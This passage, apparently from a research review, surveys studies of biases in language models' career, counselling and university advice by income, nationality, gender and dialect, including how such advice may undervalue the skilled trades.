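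This evidence is weaker than the salary evidence. All 11 models had positive differences, but these ranged from 92% for Claude Sonnet 5 to differences small enough to be due to chance for five models. The overall result also came largely from 2024. It may be partly explained by AI programmes often being new. A new programme may have plenty of students but no graduates yet, so a model that predicts graduates too early will overestimate their number. When the researchers kept only programmes with a record from the year before, the gap fell to 14.57%, and the lower end of its confidence interval was less than a percentage point above zero.

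It is also unclear how such an error would affect a student. Someone who hears that many people graduate in AI might take it as a sign of a thriving field or as a warning about competition for jobs.

### What the preference for AI means for the trades

None of these comparisons includes manual work. The non-AI jobs in the salary experiment had the same occupation codes as the AI jobs and came from a visa programme for degree-level work, so they were mostly professional. The neighbouring programmes all taught computing. The experiments therefore show a preference for one fashionable field over closely related ones. A model could overestimate machine-learning salaries by a tenth and still show no bias between electricians and accountants.

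Occupational prestige also doesn't easily explain the salary result, because two jobs with the same occupation code would normally share a prestige rating. An AI job title may carry prestige of its own, and GPT-4's inflated ratings of chatbot trainers and other digital jobs suggest the same. But if the models were only following the usual prestige rankings, physicians and lawyers would probably come before anyone in computing. AI was often first in the career lists, and the study doesn't report what came first when AI didn't.

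The trades could still lose out indirectly, because overestimating AI salaries makes them look worse by comparison. Suppose an 18-year-old compares a trade that pays $70,000 with an AI job that pays $150,000, and the model estimates the trade's pay correctly but overestimates the AI salary by the average 11%. The model would put the AI job at about $166,500, widening the gap from $80,000 to $96,500. Nobody has checked whether these models estimate tradespeople's pay correctly, and if they overestimated that as well, the distortion would be smaller.

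Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible origins for the preference, none of which the experiments test. Public writing associates AI with growth, developers tell models that they are AI assistants, and training on human preferences may reward ambitious-sounding answers. The last would be the most worrying for the trades, because it could just as easily lead models to favour medicine or management over plumbing.

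### Which jobs models give to invented people

Studies in which models invent people offer some indirect evidence on the trades. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to write a 200-word description of a person, then list the person's occupation, class, religion, politics and other attributes. Some requests gave only a first name, chosen as typical of a gender, ethnic group or generation, and others used a label such as "a Hispanic man". The task did not involve advice or job seekers.

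The study's tables list the five most common occupations for each of 12 groups, for every model and both kinds of request, which makes 96 lists. One list contains only refusals because Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined all requests that used the label "White". A trade, or something close to one, appears in six of the other 95.

| Model | Group | Request used | Trades among the five most common occupations |
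|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Men | First names | Mechanic (1.2%), electrician (0.6%) |
| GPT-4o mini | Hispanic people | Label | Construction foreman (10%), mechanic (4%) |
| Command R+ | Hispanic people | Label | Mechanic (6%) |
| Command R+ | Generation X | Label | Contractor (12%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Generation X | Label | Electrician (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Baby Boomers | Label | Mechanic (6%) |

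Even this count is generous, since a foreman supervises and a contractor may run a business or write software. The lists for women and for White, Black and Asian people include no trades. Plumbers and welders don't appear on any list.

The lists leave out rarer answers, so they may omit some trades. With names typical of Black Americans, Command R+'s five most common occupations cover only 44% of the descriptions. But for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and men's names, the top five add up to 100%. Of 500 men, 476 were engineers, six were mechanics and three were electricians. The instructions asked for a single word after each heading, so the model could have shortened "software engineer" to "engineer". That may partly explain the number of engineers, but it wouldn't explain why there were so few mechanics.

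Wang and colleagues did not compare the occupations with employment figures, because they considered real distributions hard to obtain. Nine tradesmen in 500 is well below the proportion among American men. But the characters weren't meant to be a representative sample, and they were unrepresentative in other respects. For example, GPT-4o mini made 99.8% of the people with men's names politically liberal.

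The favoured occupations aren't the most prestigious ones either. GPT-4o mini's most common answers for men's names were graphic designer (47.6%), teacher (21.6%) and social worker (13.8%). Surgeons or judges appear in only three of the 95 lists, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet described a neurosurgeon in 40% of its responses to requests with the label "Black". Command R+ favoured prestigious occupations the most, with lawyer as its most common answer for "man" and chief executive for "woman". The other models' answers seem to reflect a tendency to describe people with degrees or desk jobs more than a preference for prestige.

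*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* does use employment figures, and its results point in the same direction. Professionals make up 10.4% of the world's workers, but 26.6% to 62.2% of the people its eight models invented. Professionals and managers together made up about 76% of the people Llama 4 invented, compared with 14% of real workers. The same two groups account for about 66% of the occupations mentioned in books, so the models may be reproducing how often writers mention each kind of job.

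In a much smaller test, *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) had GPT-4o create ten personas. All ten worked in technology, business or management, including a software engineer, a digital marketer, a product manager and a chief executive. Ten personas are far too few to estimate a rate, but the result is consistent with the larger studies.

### Naming is not recommending

A model that seldom mentions electricians might still recommend the job to someone who asks for advice. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found a similar gap for product brands. When asked to name a running-shoe brand, models answer Nike, but when asked to recommend one, they answer Brooks. Across 102 models, the named brand differed from the recommended one in 26 of 42 product categories. The named brands were market leaders, while the recommended ones were mostly niche or specialist.

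If careers work the same way, the jobs a model gives invented people and its ratings of occupations could both be poor guides to its advice. The brand results also don't indicate which careers that advice would favor, because it is unclear whether a specialist running shoe corresponds to a machine-learning job or an apprenticeship with a good local electrician.

Parikh also traced the recommendations through the training of three open models. The initial training on text already linked the recommended brands with advice. The next step, training on example answers, mostly didn't change the models' choices. Preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers is better, then shifted those choices by 11 to 24 percentage points in all three models, although the preference data contained almost no brands. It also changed other choices, and models that had chosen ketchup as a sauce switched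 to pesto. Parikh suspects that the models developers use to judge answers caused these changes, but hasn't established this.

Career advice could become biased in the same indirect way. Preference training might lead a model to favour degrees, or AI, even if no rater compared a degree with an apprenticeship. A developer would then find no biased career advice in the preference data, and would have to test the finished model's recommendations instead.

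## School counselling advice for richer and poorer students

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, give richer and poorer students different advice. When the models had almost no other information about a student, their responses showed lower expectations for low-income students and higher expectations for affluent ones. Most of the difference disappeared when the models were also given grades and attendance figures.

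### One vignette and its answer options

The researchers told each model to act as a school counsellor with 15 years of experience. They gave it a short description of a student, one question and four lettered options, and asked it to reply with a single letter.

In the simplest version of the college counselling task, the prompt tells the model only that a low-income student has come up for college recommendations. The model then answers three questions about what the counsellor would recommend, from joining the workforce (1 point) to a good university (4 points), the student's potential, from below average to exceptional, and the student's future, from the service industry to a professional career. The college counselling score is the average of the three answers.

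The researchers then sent the same text again, changing only the label "low-income". They used 14 labels in all: four for socioeconomic status (low-income, working-class, middle-class and affluent), eight combinations of race and gender, and two for immigrant background. A control version said only "a student".

The study used 900 vignettes, ten for each combination of ten counselling situations and nine levels of detail. Some vignettes added only impressions, such as that the student was hardworking or sometimes disengaged. Others gave concrete facts. An average student typically had a grade point average of 2.8 out of 4, 88% attendance, one extracurricular activity, no disciplinary record and teachers who described them as average. A few vignettes paired good grades with a teacher's complaint, or poor grades with praise. Six models answered three questions about each of 15 versions of every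 vignette, for a total of 243,000 answers.

In four of the ten situations, such as disciplinary referrals, the answers to the three questions didn't agree well enough to justify averaging them. The main results therefore cover the other six, including college counselling, graduation planning and course placement.

### What the label changed

Low-income students had their largest shortfall in graduation planning. Given only the label, the models scored them 0.59 points below the control and affluent students 0.39 above it, a gap of 0.98 on a scale from 1 to 4. In college counselling, low-income students scored 0.42 below the control and affluent students 0.47 above it, a gap of 0.89. Working-class students scored similarly to low-income students.

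A shortfall of 0.59 is equivalent to the models moving 59 of every 100 answers down by one option. The graduation planning score averages three questions, about the student's future, their potential and their likelihood of success, and only the first is about careers. The published averages don't show whether the models marked low-income students down equally on all three or mostly on ability, but Adamczyk and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could analyse the career question separately.

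They also report each group's difference from the control instead of the control's own score. That score would be useful because it would show whether the default recommendation for an unlabelled student was nearer to the workforce or to a good university.

Of the 756 comparisons, which covered six situations, nine levels of detail and 14 labels, only 111 (14.7%) remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. This low overall rate is weak evidence that class has little effect, because only 216 comparisons involved a socioeconomic label. In more than half of all comparisons, the models also had information on grades and attendance, which left little room for the label to affect the advice. Some of the 111 significant differences favoured the labelled group.

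When a vignette described a student in vague negative terms, the models scored nearly every labelled group higher than the unlabelled control, as though any mention of background were a reason for leniency. The control is therefore not a fully neutral baseline. Comparing low-income students directly with affluent ones avoids this problem, so the gaps of 0.98 and 0.89 are the better measure.

### Why detail mattered so much

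The average absolute difference from the control across the four socioeconomic labels was 0.31 points when the models had only the label, and 0.08 when they also had average grades and attendance. Some of the 0.08 may be chance, because random differences also produce a positive average when their signs are ignored.

The models most likely used the label to fill in missing information. A counsellor who must pick one of four options for a "low-income student" and cannot ask questions can only guess from what usually happens to such students. Grades make that guess unnecessary. If the models were simply biased against poorer students, they would presumably have kept rating them lower even when grades were given. But the wording of the vignettes explains part of the improvement. A vignette that says teachers consider a student average nearly answers the question about potential, so any model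 will give similar answers whatever the student's income.

More information about a student didn't always bring the scores closer to equality. The models rated whether a student's difficulties came from lack of effort or from outside causes. When the description was vague and positive, their ratings for working-class students were 0.23 points closer to lack of effort than their ratings for the control. When the description included average grades and attendance, the ratings for working-class students were 0.29 points closer to outside causes than those for the control.

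An 18-year-old who asks a short question such as "I'm from a low-income family and I've just finished school, what should I do?" gives a chat model little more information than the audit's barest vignette. The audit suggests that this user could get less ambitious advice than a classmate who mentioned well-off parents, and that adding grades, interests and plans would remove most of the difference. Leaving out the family's income would also remove it, but then the model couldn't use that information to suggest grants or cheaper courses.

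However, the audit only loosely resembles a real chat. Its models were advising a school about a student rather than answering the student, and few people describe themselves as affluent in a chat. A chat model can also ask for missing facts before giving advice, and Adamczyk and colleagues recommend that developers design counselling tools to do so.

Research on models as tutors suggests that detail about a student may not always help. Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, asked models to choose or write explanations for a student described by a single characteristic. Of the characteristics tested, income produced the highest average bias in the three main models. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student using friends swapping apples and oranges, and to a high-income student using international business and investments. Weissburg and colleagues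 note that their tests resemble a first meeting, and that a tutor might correct itself as it learns more.

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gave four models much fuller profiles of Indian and American students, including the type of college they attended. Income still had a significant effect in every model and both countries. At the Indian Institutes of Technology, low-income or lower-caste students received explanations with a reading level about 0.9 of a school grade below those for their privileged classmates. These colleges are extremely hard to get into, so a place at one is strong evidence of ability, but it didn't cancel the effect of income. This suggests that adding facts to a profile may not be enough to remove that effect. It doesn't contradict the counselling result outright, because the reading level of an explanation isn't career advice, and a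 college's name isn't a record of grades.

### Differences between the six models

GPT-5.2 was the least biased of the six models. Averaged over situations and levels of detail, its scores differed significantly from the control for only one of the 14 labels, "working-class". Grok 4.1 Fast separated the classes most, with the largest penalties for low-income and working-class students and the largest bonus for affluent ones. GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek Chat were close to the six-model average.

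DeepSeek Reasoner, a version that works through a problem before answering, behaved differently from the other models. It was relatively unfavourable to middle-class and affluent students, and adding concrete facts didn't make its scores for labelled students match the control. Even when the vignette included average grades, the model scored labelled students 0.29 points higher than the unlabelled student. Adding detail therefore helps on average across models, but users can't rely on it with every model.

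These overall figures can make a model look fairer than it is in the cases that matter most. DeepSeek Chat scored low-income students only 0.03 points below the control over all six situations and nine levels of detail. A school that looked only at that number would miss any large gap that appeared only in graduation planning with little information.

The single-letter format forces a model that is almost evenly divided between two options to choose one, so a slight lean can turn into a full point. In a written answer, the same lean might only change the order of two suggestions. The format also rules out answers that a good counsellor would often give, such as describing two routes and what each costs. But it makes scoring simple and repeatable. When the researchers ran part of the test five times on DeepSeek Chat, the results correlated at 0.89.

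### A status ladder in the answer options

Adamczyk and colleagues convert letter answers into points, and on the questions about college and careers they treat a higher score as more favourable to the student. A professional career therefore counts as a better answer than the service industry, and a good university as better than the workforce, whatever the student wants and whatever the jobs pay. An audit for prestige bias ought to test roughly these assumptions.

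The skilled trades have no obvious place on this scale. An electrician isn't a professional in the usual sense, and a plumber who runs a home-service business might belong to the "service industry" or to none of the options. The paper gives only the two ends of each scale, so an apprenticeship may fall in between, but it would still score lower than a university place. A model that recommended an excellent apprenticeship to a low-income student who wanted one would appear in the results as biased against that student.

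The researchers interpret the gap as a disadvantage for poorer students, and there is a good case for that. The models also scored affluent students higher for course placement and gifted programmes, where the choice is between easier and harder lessons and no trade is on offer. A label about family income is a poor reason to think a child less gifted. Advice against university may also cost a poorer student more. In American figures cited by Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, people who grew up in the poorest fifth of families and didn't finish college had a 45% chance of staying in the poorest fifth and a 5% chance of reaching the richest. Those with a degree had about four times the odds of reaching the top. (The figures date from 2008, and people who finish college differ from those who don't in other ways, so the degree can't take all the credit.)

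The same numbers could also mean that the models withhold practical options from richer students. The models moved affluent students up the scale by 0.39 and 0.47 points, nearly as far as they moved low-income students down. If the advice for the unlabelled student was about right, an affluent 18-year-old with middling grades and a liking for practical work would hear too much about university and too little about apprenticeships. A trade would seem unsuitable because of their parents' money, which has no bearing on whether they would be good at it or enjoy it. Matching a job's prestige to the family's status would be a form of prestige bias, and it would harm both richer and poorer students.

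The two interpretations are compatible, but the evidence isn't equally strong for both. Only the first makes much sense for ability, because nobody benefits when a model underestimates them. For careers, the published scores can't show which interpretation fits better. A model could also take the question about the student's future as a request for a prediction. Students from poor families reach professional jobs less often, so a lower answer might be an accurate forecast for the group. It would still be a bad basis for advice, because a counsellor who steers poor students towards the jobs they usually get helps keep them out of professional ones.

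Research on human advisers is more open about this problem. In *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, Ichino, Mealli and Viviens (2025) studied Dutch primary teachers, who recommend each pupil for one of several secondary tracks, from vocational to pre-university. They write that they know of no consensus on what makes one recommendation better than another. They explicitly assume that a pupil who can complete a harder track is better off doing so, and that changing track has a downside. Given the second assumption, sending everybody to the hardest track is no longer the best policy.

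The Dutch system lets teachers raise a recommendation if the pupil later does better than expected on a national test. Ichino and colleagues compared pupils who just reached the required score with pupils who just missed it. For pupils who would finish whichever track they started on, the recommendation decides the outcome. The chance to upgrade moved at least 6% of these pupils to a harder track. It also moved up at least 7% of the pupils who would end up in the easier track anyway, and those who moved up then had to switch back. The researchers judged the gains larger than the losses unless one gives unrealistically high weight to the harm of switching. Upgrades also made the system fairer to poorer pupils, whom teachers had tended to underrate. This fits the finding that models rely less on class when they have hard facts.

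This approach still ranks vocational schooling below academic schooling. It counts a pupil as a loss if they could manage the academic track but stay on the vocational one because they would rather be a carpenter. But readers can see this assumption and reject it, and the method counts errors in both directions. An audit of models can't fully copy the method, because invented students have no later outcomes to check the advice against.

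Simpler methods can show whether advice differs without ranking the options by prestige. *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations* (2023) varied the race, gender, socioeconomic status and test results of invented pupils and found significant disparities in the majors that ChatGPT suggested. Among other measures, it used the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of majors on both lists by the number on either. If a richer and a poorer pupil each get five suggestions and share three, the coefficient is 3/7, or about 0.43. Calculating it does not require deciding whether nursing is better than economics. Weissburg and colleagues likewise count a departure from the average in either direction as bias, since a lesson can be too easy or too hard. Such measures can show that class changes the advice, but not which student got worse advice.

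### Universities suggested to richer and poorer applicants

*Where Should I Study?* shows a class difference in a setting closer to ordinary chat, because the invented user writes in the first person and the model can name any university. The user is a final-year undergraduate who states their gender, nationality and financial background (high, moderate or low class). They ask for three universities, with master's programmes, where they have a good chance of acceptance.

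The researchers scored each university's reputation by its place in the 2024 QS World University Rankings:

reputation = (1,200 − rank) ÷ 1,199

The top university scores 1, and universities that are unranked or ranked 1,200th or lower score 0. The table shows the average score for each class and, in brackets, the rank that would produce it.

| Model | High-class | Moderate-class | Low-class |
|---|---|---|---|
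| Mistral-7B | 0.96 (44th) | 0.67 (397th) | 0.57 (513th) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 (116th) | 0.85 (186th) | 0.79 (249th) |
| Gemma-7B | 0.65 (415th) | 0.57 (515th) | 0.55 (539th) |

All three models suggested less prestigious universities to poorer applicants, and the difference was very large for Mistral. The effect also appeared when users mentioned only their financial background. In that case, Mistral most often suggested Stanford to high-class users, the University of California, Los Angeles to moderate-class users and the University of Texas at Austin to low-class users.

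The study calls this "digital gatekeeping", because the models filter out top universities for poorer applicants although many of those universities offer scholarships. Poorer students' need for an affordable university doesn't explain all of the suggestions. Gemma most often suggested Boston University to low-class users and Oxford to high-class users. Boston University is less prestigious than Oxford, but it is a private institution with high fees.

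The request for a good chance of acceptance may explain part of the gap. The basic prompt didn't mention grades, so the models may have treated a poor background as a sign of a weaker application. If so, they used class as a substitute for missing facts, as in the counselling audit. The researchers report that the models' biases persisted when another version of the prompt gave the user a distinction and impressive internships, but the results they discuss in detail for that version concern gender.

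The paper sensibly scores universities on accessibility as well as reputation. The accessibility score falls with the distance between the capitals of the student's country and the university's. High reputation with low accessibility would suggest that a model favours prestige, while the reverse would suggest that it takes students' constraints into account but may limit their options. All three models recommended more accessible universities to poorer users, which would support the second interpretation. But these scores deserve little weight, because distance doesn't measure fees and some of the numbers look wrong. With the paper's settings for high-class users, even a university on the opposite side of the globe would score about 0.135, yet Gemma's average for those users is only 0.125.

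The three models are also small and date from 2024, with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger and newer models may not show a gap as wide as Mistral's, since GPT-5.2 did well in the counselling audit.

### Leniency toward poorer applicants in admissions

Models can favour poorer students when they decide university admissions rather than advise on who should apply. Nghiem and colleagues generated 30,000 fictional applicants whose grades, test scores and activities correlated with family income about as they do in reality. Four small open models acted as admissions committee members at 60 American universities and answered "admit" or "reject".

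The researchers then estimated how each characteristic changed the odds of admission for applicants with similar academic records at similarly selective universities. Depending on the model and the prompt, having a fee waiver, which excuses low-income applicants from the application fee, multiplied the odds by 1.6 to 4.2, and being a first-generation student, meaning that the applicant's parents didn't go to college, multiplied them by 1.9 to 10.3. These figures exclude Llama 3.1, which rejected almost every applicant.

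The preference for poorer applicants could be strong even among the best applicants. When Gemma 2 was given the acceptance rates of the most selective universities, it admitted 27% of the academically strongest applicants from the poorest fifth, more than four times the rate for equally strong applicants from the richest fifth. However, the models mildly favoured applicants from richer postcodes and private schools, which are less direct signs of wealth.

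Asking the models to justify their decisions changed the size of these effects but not their direction. The advantage for first-generation students shrank in all three models, while the advantage for students with fee waivers grew in two and shrank in one. The models often cited hardship as a reason to admit someone with a weaker record, though their explanations may not reflect what drove the decisions.

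Class had a large effect on the admissions models, in the opposite direction to the effect in the counselling audit. The audit suggests that the effect should have been small, because the admissions models had full academic records. The two studies had no models in common, which may explain some of the difference. The role probably matters too. American universities often say that they consider the obstacles an applicant has overcome, so a model imitating an admissions officer may have learned to reward a poor background. Text about school counselling is more likely to link poverty with not going to university.

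The wording of the label may matter too. In the counselling audit, students labelled "first-generation" received slightly favourable treatment overall, while low-income students didn't. Adamczyk and colleagues classed the label as an immigrant background, but in American schools it usually means the first in the family to go to college, and the models may well have responded to that meaning. If so, two descriptions that often fit the same student had opposite effects on the advice.

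## Job suggestions that change with nationality, gender and dialect

Models have suggested different careers depending on family income and other personal details. Earlier audits found that they favoured different jobs for different nationalities and genders, and linked a non-standard dialect with less prestigious work. Most of those audits tested models that are now outdated, and newer models behave differently, in one respect showing the opposite pattern. The bias these studies examine is that models suggest trades and low-paid work to some groups more than to others, which is different from undervaluing the trades for everyone.

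### A laid-off friend in 2023

*The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, by Abel Salinas and colleagues, tested the job recommendations of ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and Meta's LLaMA. The researchers wrote three versions of a question about a friend in the United States who had just lost a job. In one, the user says the friend will have to go back to Mexico if she doesn't find work, and asks what jobs she should look into. Within each version, only the country and the pronoun varied. The researchers used 19 foreign countries and a shorter baseline question that mentioned no country. They put every combination to each model 50 times and asked for the average yearly pay of each job.

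ChatGPT suggested 614 different job titles and LLaMA 6,106. The researchers grouped titles with similar embeddings, which gave 17 groups for ChatGPT and 19 for LLaMA. The groups are too coarse to isolate the skilled trades. One ChatGPT group, for example, combined mechanics with drivers, warehouse workers and farm labourers.

ChatGPT suggested very different jobs for Mexican friends than for friends of other nationalities. On two of the three questions, it suggested work in software engineering or quality assurance in over 90% of its answers for every other nationality. For Mexicans, it suggested such work in fewer than 15% of its answers to each of the three questions. The table shows the median pay of the suggested jobs for some of the countries.

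| Country mentioned | ChatGPT, man | ChatGPT, woman | LLaMA, man | LLaMA, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $33,000 | $45,000 | $59,000 | $56,000 |
| Mexico | $30,000 | $29,000 | $45,000 | $43,000 |
| Japan | $87,000 | $85,000 | $58,000 | $60,000 |
| India | $88,000 | $93,000 | $80,000 | $77,000 |
| Spain | $89,000 | $89,000 | $67,000 | $50,000 |
| Switzerland | $106,000 | $105,000 | $67,000 | $53,000 |

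For the 18 countries other than Mexico, ChatGPT's median salaries were all between $85,000 and $106,000, roughly three times the Mexican figure. Salinas and colleagues link the gap to a history of discrimination against Mexican Americans and to hostile media coverage in the training data.

The baseline complicates this explanation, because a man whose country the user didn't mention was suggested jobs paying $33,000, almost the same as a Mexican man. By that measure, the other 18 countries look as unusual as Mexico does, possibly because a foreigner who must leave the United States unless he finds a job probably has a work visa, and such visas often require degree-level work. ChatGPT may have suggested jobs suited to an engineer on a visa when the user mentioned India or Switzerland, and jobs suited to a labourer when the user mentioned Mexico. That would still be a stereotype about Mexicans,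 but part of the gap would reflect a sensible guess about the other nationalities. The researchers didn't test this, and they note that the baseline question differed from the others by several words.

The baseline also gives a little evidence about what ChatGPT recommends by default. On the third question, it suggested retail work in nearly every baseline answer, compared with at most 61% for any nationality, so it didn't always direct an unknown person towards professional work. But a friend who has just been laid off may need money quickly, and an 18-year-old asking about careers would probably get other suggestions.

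Gender changed the suggestions too. Both models recommended electrician, mechanic, plumber and welder more often to men, and assistant and administrative jobs more often to women. The paper shows this in a coloured word cloud and gives no percentages for the trades. Its nearest figure is for drivers, labourers and mechanics as a group. On two of the three questions, ChatGPT was over 20 percentage points more likely to suggest jobs in this group to men. LLaMA's largest gender difference for any group was under 10 points.

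The researchers then compared the models' answers with 2021 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for the job titles that appeared in both. ChatGPT tended to recommend a job more to men if more men did it. LLaMA mostly did the same, but slightly favoured women for engineer and police officer. Both models understated the pay gap between men and women, and ChatGPT's salary estimates for the two were almost equal. ChatGPT's suggestions therefore often matched who does which job, but they were still poor advice, because a particular woman can't tell from the small number of women in plumbing whether she would enjoy it or do well.

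### Dialect and prestige scores

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) uses prestige scores more directly than any other study of how models treat different groups. The researchers gave models tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and in Standard American English. For example, they paired a text beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" with one beginning "I am so happy". None of the prompts mentioned the writer's race.

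The researchers placed each tweet in a prompt about the writer's occupation and recorded the probability that the model gave to each job as the next word. For 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, they calculated:

association = average of log(probability of the job after the African American English tweet ÷ probability after the Standard American English tweet)

Suppose a model gives "cook" a probability of 1.1% after the first tweet and 1.0% after the second. The ratio is 1.1 and its logarithm is about 0.1. A positive average means the model links the job more with African American English than with the standard dialect, and a negative average means the opposite. The researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects and got similar results.

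Among the 84 occupations, the models linked psychologist, professor and economist most strongly with Standard American English. They linked cook, soldier, guard, singer, musician and comedian with African American English. On average, the models were slightly less likely to link an occupation with a writer of African American English than with a writer of Standard American English (an association of −0.046).

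Hofmann and colleagues then used a regression to predict jobs' prestige ratings in the 2012 General Social Survey, which run from 1 to 9, from these associations. The slope was −7.8, so a job whose association was 0.1 higher than another's had a predicted prestige 0.78 points lower, about the gap between software developers and electricians. The associations accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige, a correlation of about −0.44.

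That result doesn't show that the models were responding to prestige itself. The occupations most strongly associated with the standard dialect mostly require a degree, so a model that only linked the other dialect with less education would produce a similar slope. The paper's highlighted examples also include no skilled trades.

The relationship was much weaker in GPT-3.5, the only chat-era model for which the researchers could calculate it. The associations explained 2% of the variation in prestige for GPT-3.5, and the slope was not statistically significant. They explained 29% for GPT-2, about 10% for RoBERTa and 8% for T5, three older models that, unlike GPT-3.5, were not trained on human feedback. The researchers suggest that the relationship was weaker in GPT-3.5 because it linked the dialect so strongly with music and entertainment. They couldn't run the test on GPT-4 because OpenAI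 didn't provide the necessary probabilities.

But human feedback hadn't removed the prejudice. The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured most were all positive, such as "brilliant", when the prompt named Black people, but all negative, such as "lazy" and "suspicious", when it contained only a tweet in African American English.

### Names and local labour markets

First names can also affect hiring and pay recommendations. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem et al., 2024) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to act as hiring managers for 40 occupations, using 320 first names that signal race and gender. Given eight similarly qualified candidates, GPT-3.5 chose White women's names most often in 28 occupations and Llama 3 did so in 26. Men were the majority in half of the 30 occupations for which the study had US employment figures, yet GPT-3.5 favoured women's names in 23 of the 30 and Llama 3 in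 22. So models don't copy the make-up of the workforce in every task, though ChatGPT's suggestions for the laid-off friend might imply that they do. However, the models usually offered slightly lower pay to women's names, even with identical biographies, and offers to groups defined by both race and gender differed by up to 5%.

A model's advice can also be poor because it is based on the wrong labour market. Eze, Lunn and Berhane (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance*, asked six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5, about entry-level computing careers in ten African countries. Each of the 60 answers could earn one point each for mentioning the local technology industry, language or culture, a national policy and a local institution. The answers earned 85 of 240 points, or 35.4%. Llama 3 earned 67.5% of its possible points, and Mistral earned none. Some answers advised Nigerians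 to network on LinkedIn, although personal contacts often work better in many African job markets. Others recommended certificates from American cloud-computing companies without considering the exam fees or the internet access required. The study covers only computing, but the problem could be worse for the trades, since apprenticeships and licences differ greatly between countries.

### What newer models do

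*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) reused the questions about the laid-off friend with 25 countries, three languages and five small open models. The basic version of Llama 3 suggested service jobs far more often for people from some countries than for others. The version Meta tuned to follow instructions and hold conversations spread its suggestions almost evenly across countries and genders. This suggests that later training can remove much of the pattern found in 2023, but the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody seems to have put the same questions to a leading model from 2026.

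In hiring tests, newer models have favored minority names. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, short biographies that were identical except for the first name. The models answered yes or no to questions about the person, such as whether they were hireable. All 19 said yes more often for Arab and Black names than for White ones, by an average of 7.6 and 3.1 percentage points respectively. Human employers, by contrast, have tended to call back applicants with minority names less often.

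The same models strongly penalised African American English. When a short self-introduction was in this dialect instead of Standard American English, the share of "yes" answers on hireability fell by 30.5 percentage points, and the share that judged the writer educated fell by 68.8 points. Both shares fell in all 19 models. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected when training models against name bias, which is easy to check and attracts publicity. That fits the results, but the study didn't examine how developers trained the models. Some of the change since GPT-3.5 could also come from the task, because judging one person at a time differs from choosing one person from eight.

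A dialect's standing may matter apart from who speaks it. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that ten models linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with negative words about housing. The models didn't penalise Nigerian Standard English, which is prestigious within Nigeria, as consistently. That study didn't test jobs, but Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) did in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. They described two writers to ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, and asked, for example, which should visit a careers-fair stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers. All the models tended to match the dialect speaker with the job that needs less education. The bias was stronger when the prompt stated that the person wrote in a dialect than when it showed a sample, so openly naming a group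 doesn't always make models correct for bias.

Other recent results also show that the reversal is limited. In the school counselling audit by Adamczyk and colleagues, where low-income students fared worse, immigrant students did slightly better than the control overall. But the models were less likely to rate immigrant students as gifted when given little information. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models as recruiters and found that they scored women lower when a job advert used assertive, stereotypically masculine language. Adverts with coded exclusionary wording lowered the scores of non-White candidates.

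*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) is the closest test of current models as advisers to job seekers, and it found that their advice still followed traditional gender roles. It asked models for help negotiating a job offer on behalf of men and women with the same qualifications. In the larger of two experiments, with 80,000 queries, four models recommended a salary target and ranked 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate. All four set higher targets for men, by amounts ranging from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and help with relocation higher for men, although the prompts didn't mention family or preferences.

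The experiment shows that gender can still change career advice when the user has given no reason for it to. But these candidates had already chosen office careers such as marketing or consulting, so the experiment can't show whether the same models still suggest plumbing mainly to men.

Such differences can also cancel out in averages. In *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) added a gender to real questions from online forums, including questions about jobs and education. Men and women received about equally informative answers overall, but on most individual questions one gender got a noticeably better answer. Some of that is probably chance, since a model's answers vary each time.

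### Equal treatment can still undervalue the trades

If a model suggests a trade to 30 of every 100 men and 2 of every 100 women with the same interests and skills, its developer could remove the difference by raising the women's figure to 30, moving both to 16, or lowering the men's to 2. An audit that only compares groups would give all three versions a perfect score, but the third version would leave women no better informed and deprive many men of a suggestion that might have suited them.

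The last version may also be the easiest for a developer to adopt. Audits tend to treat manual or low-paid suggestions to a disadvantaged group as the harm, so a model that stops mentioning such jobs to anyone avoids criticism. The opposite correction could widen the gap between men and women. If the developer made the original model suggest trades 50% more often to everyone, the figures would become 45 men and 3 women, and the gap would grow from 28 points to 42.

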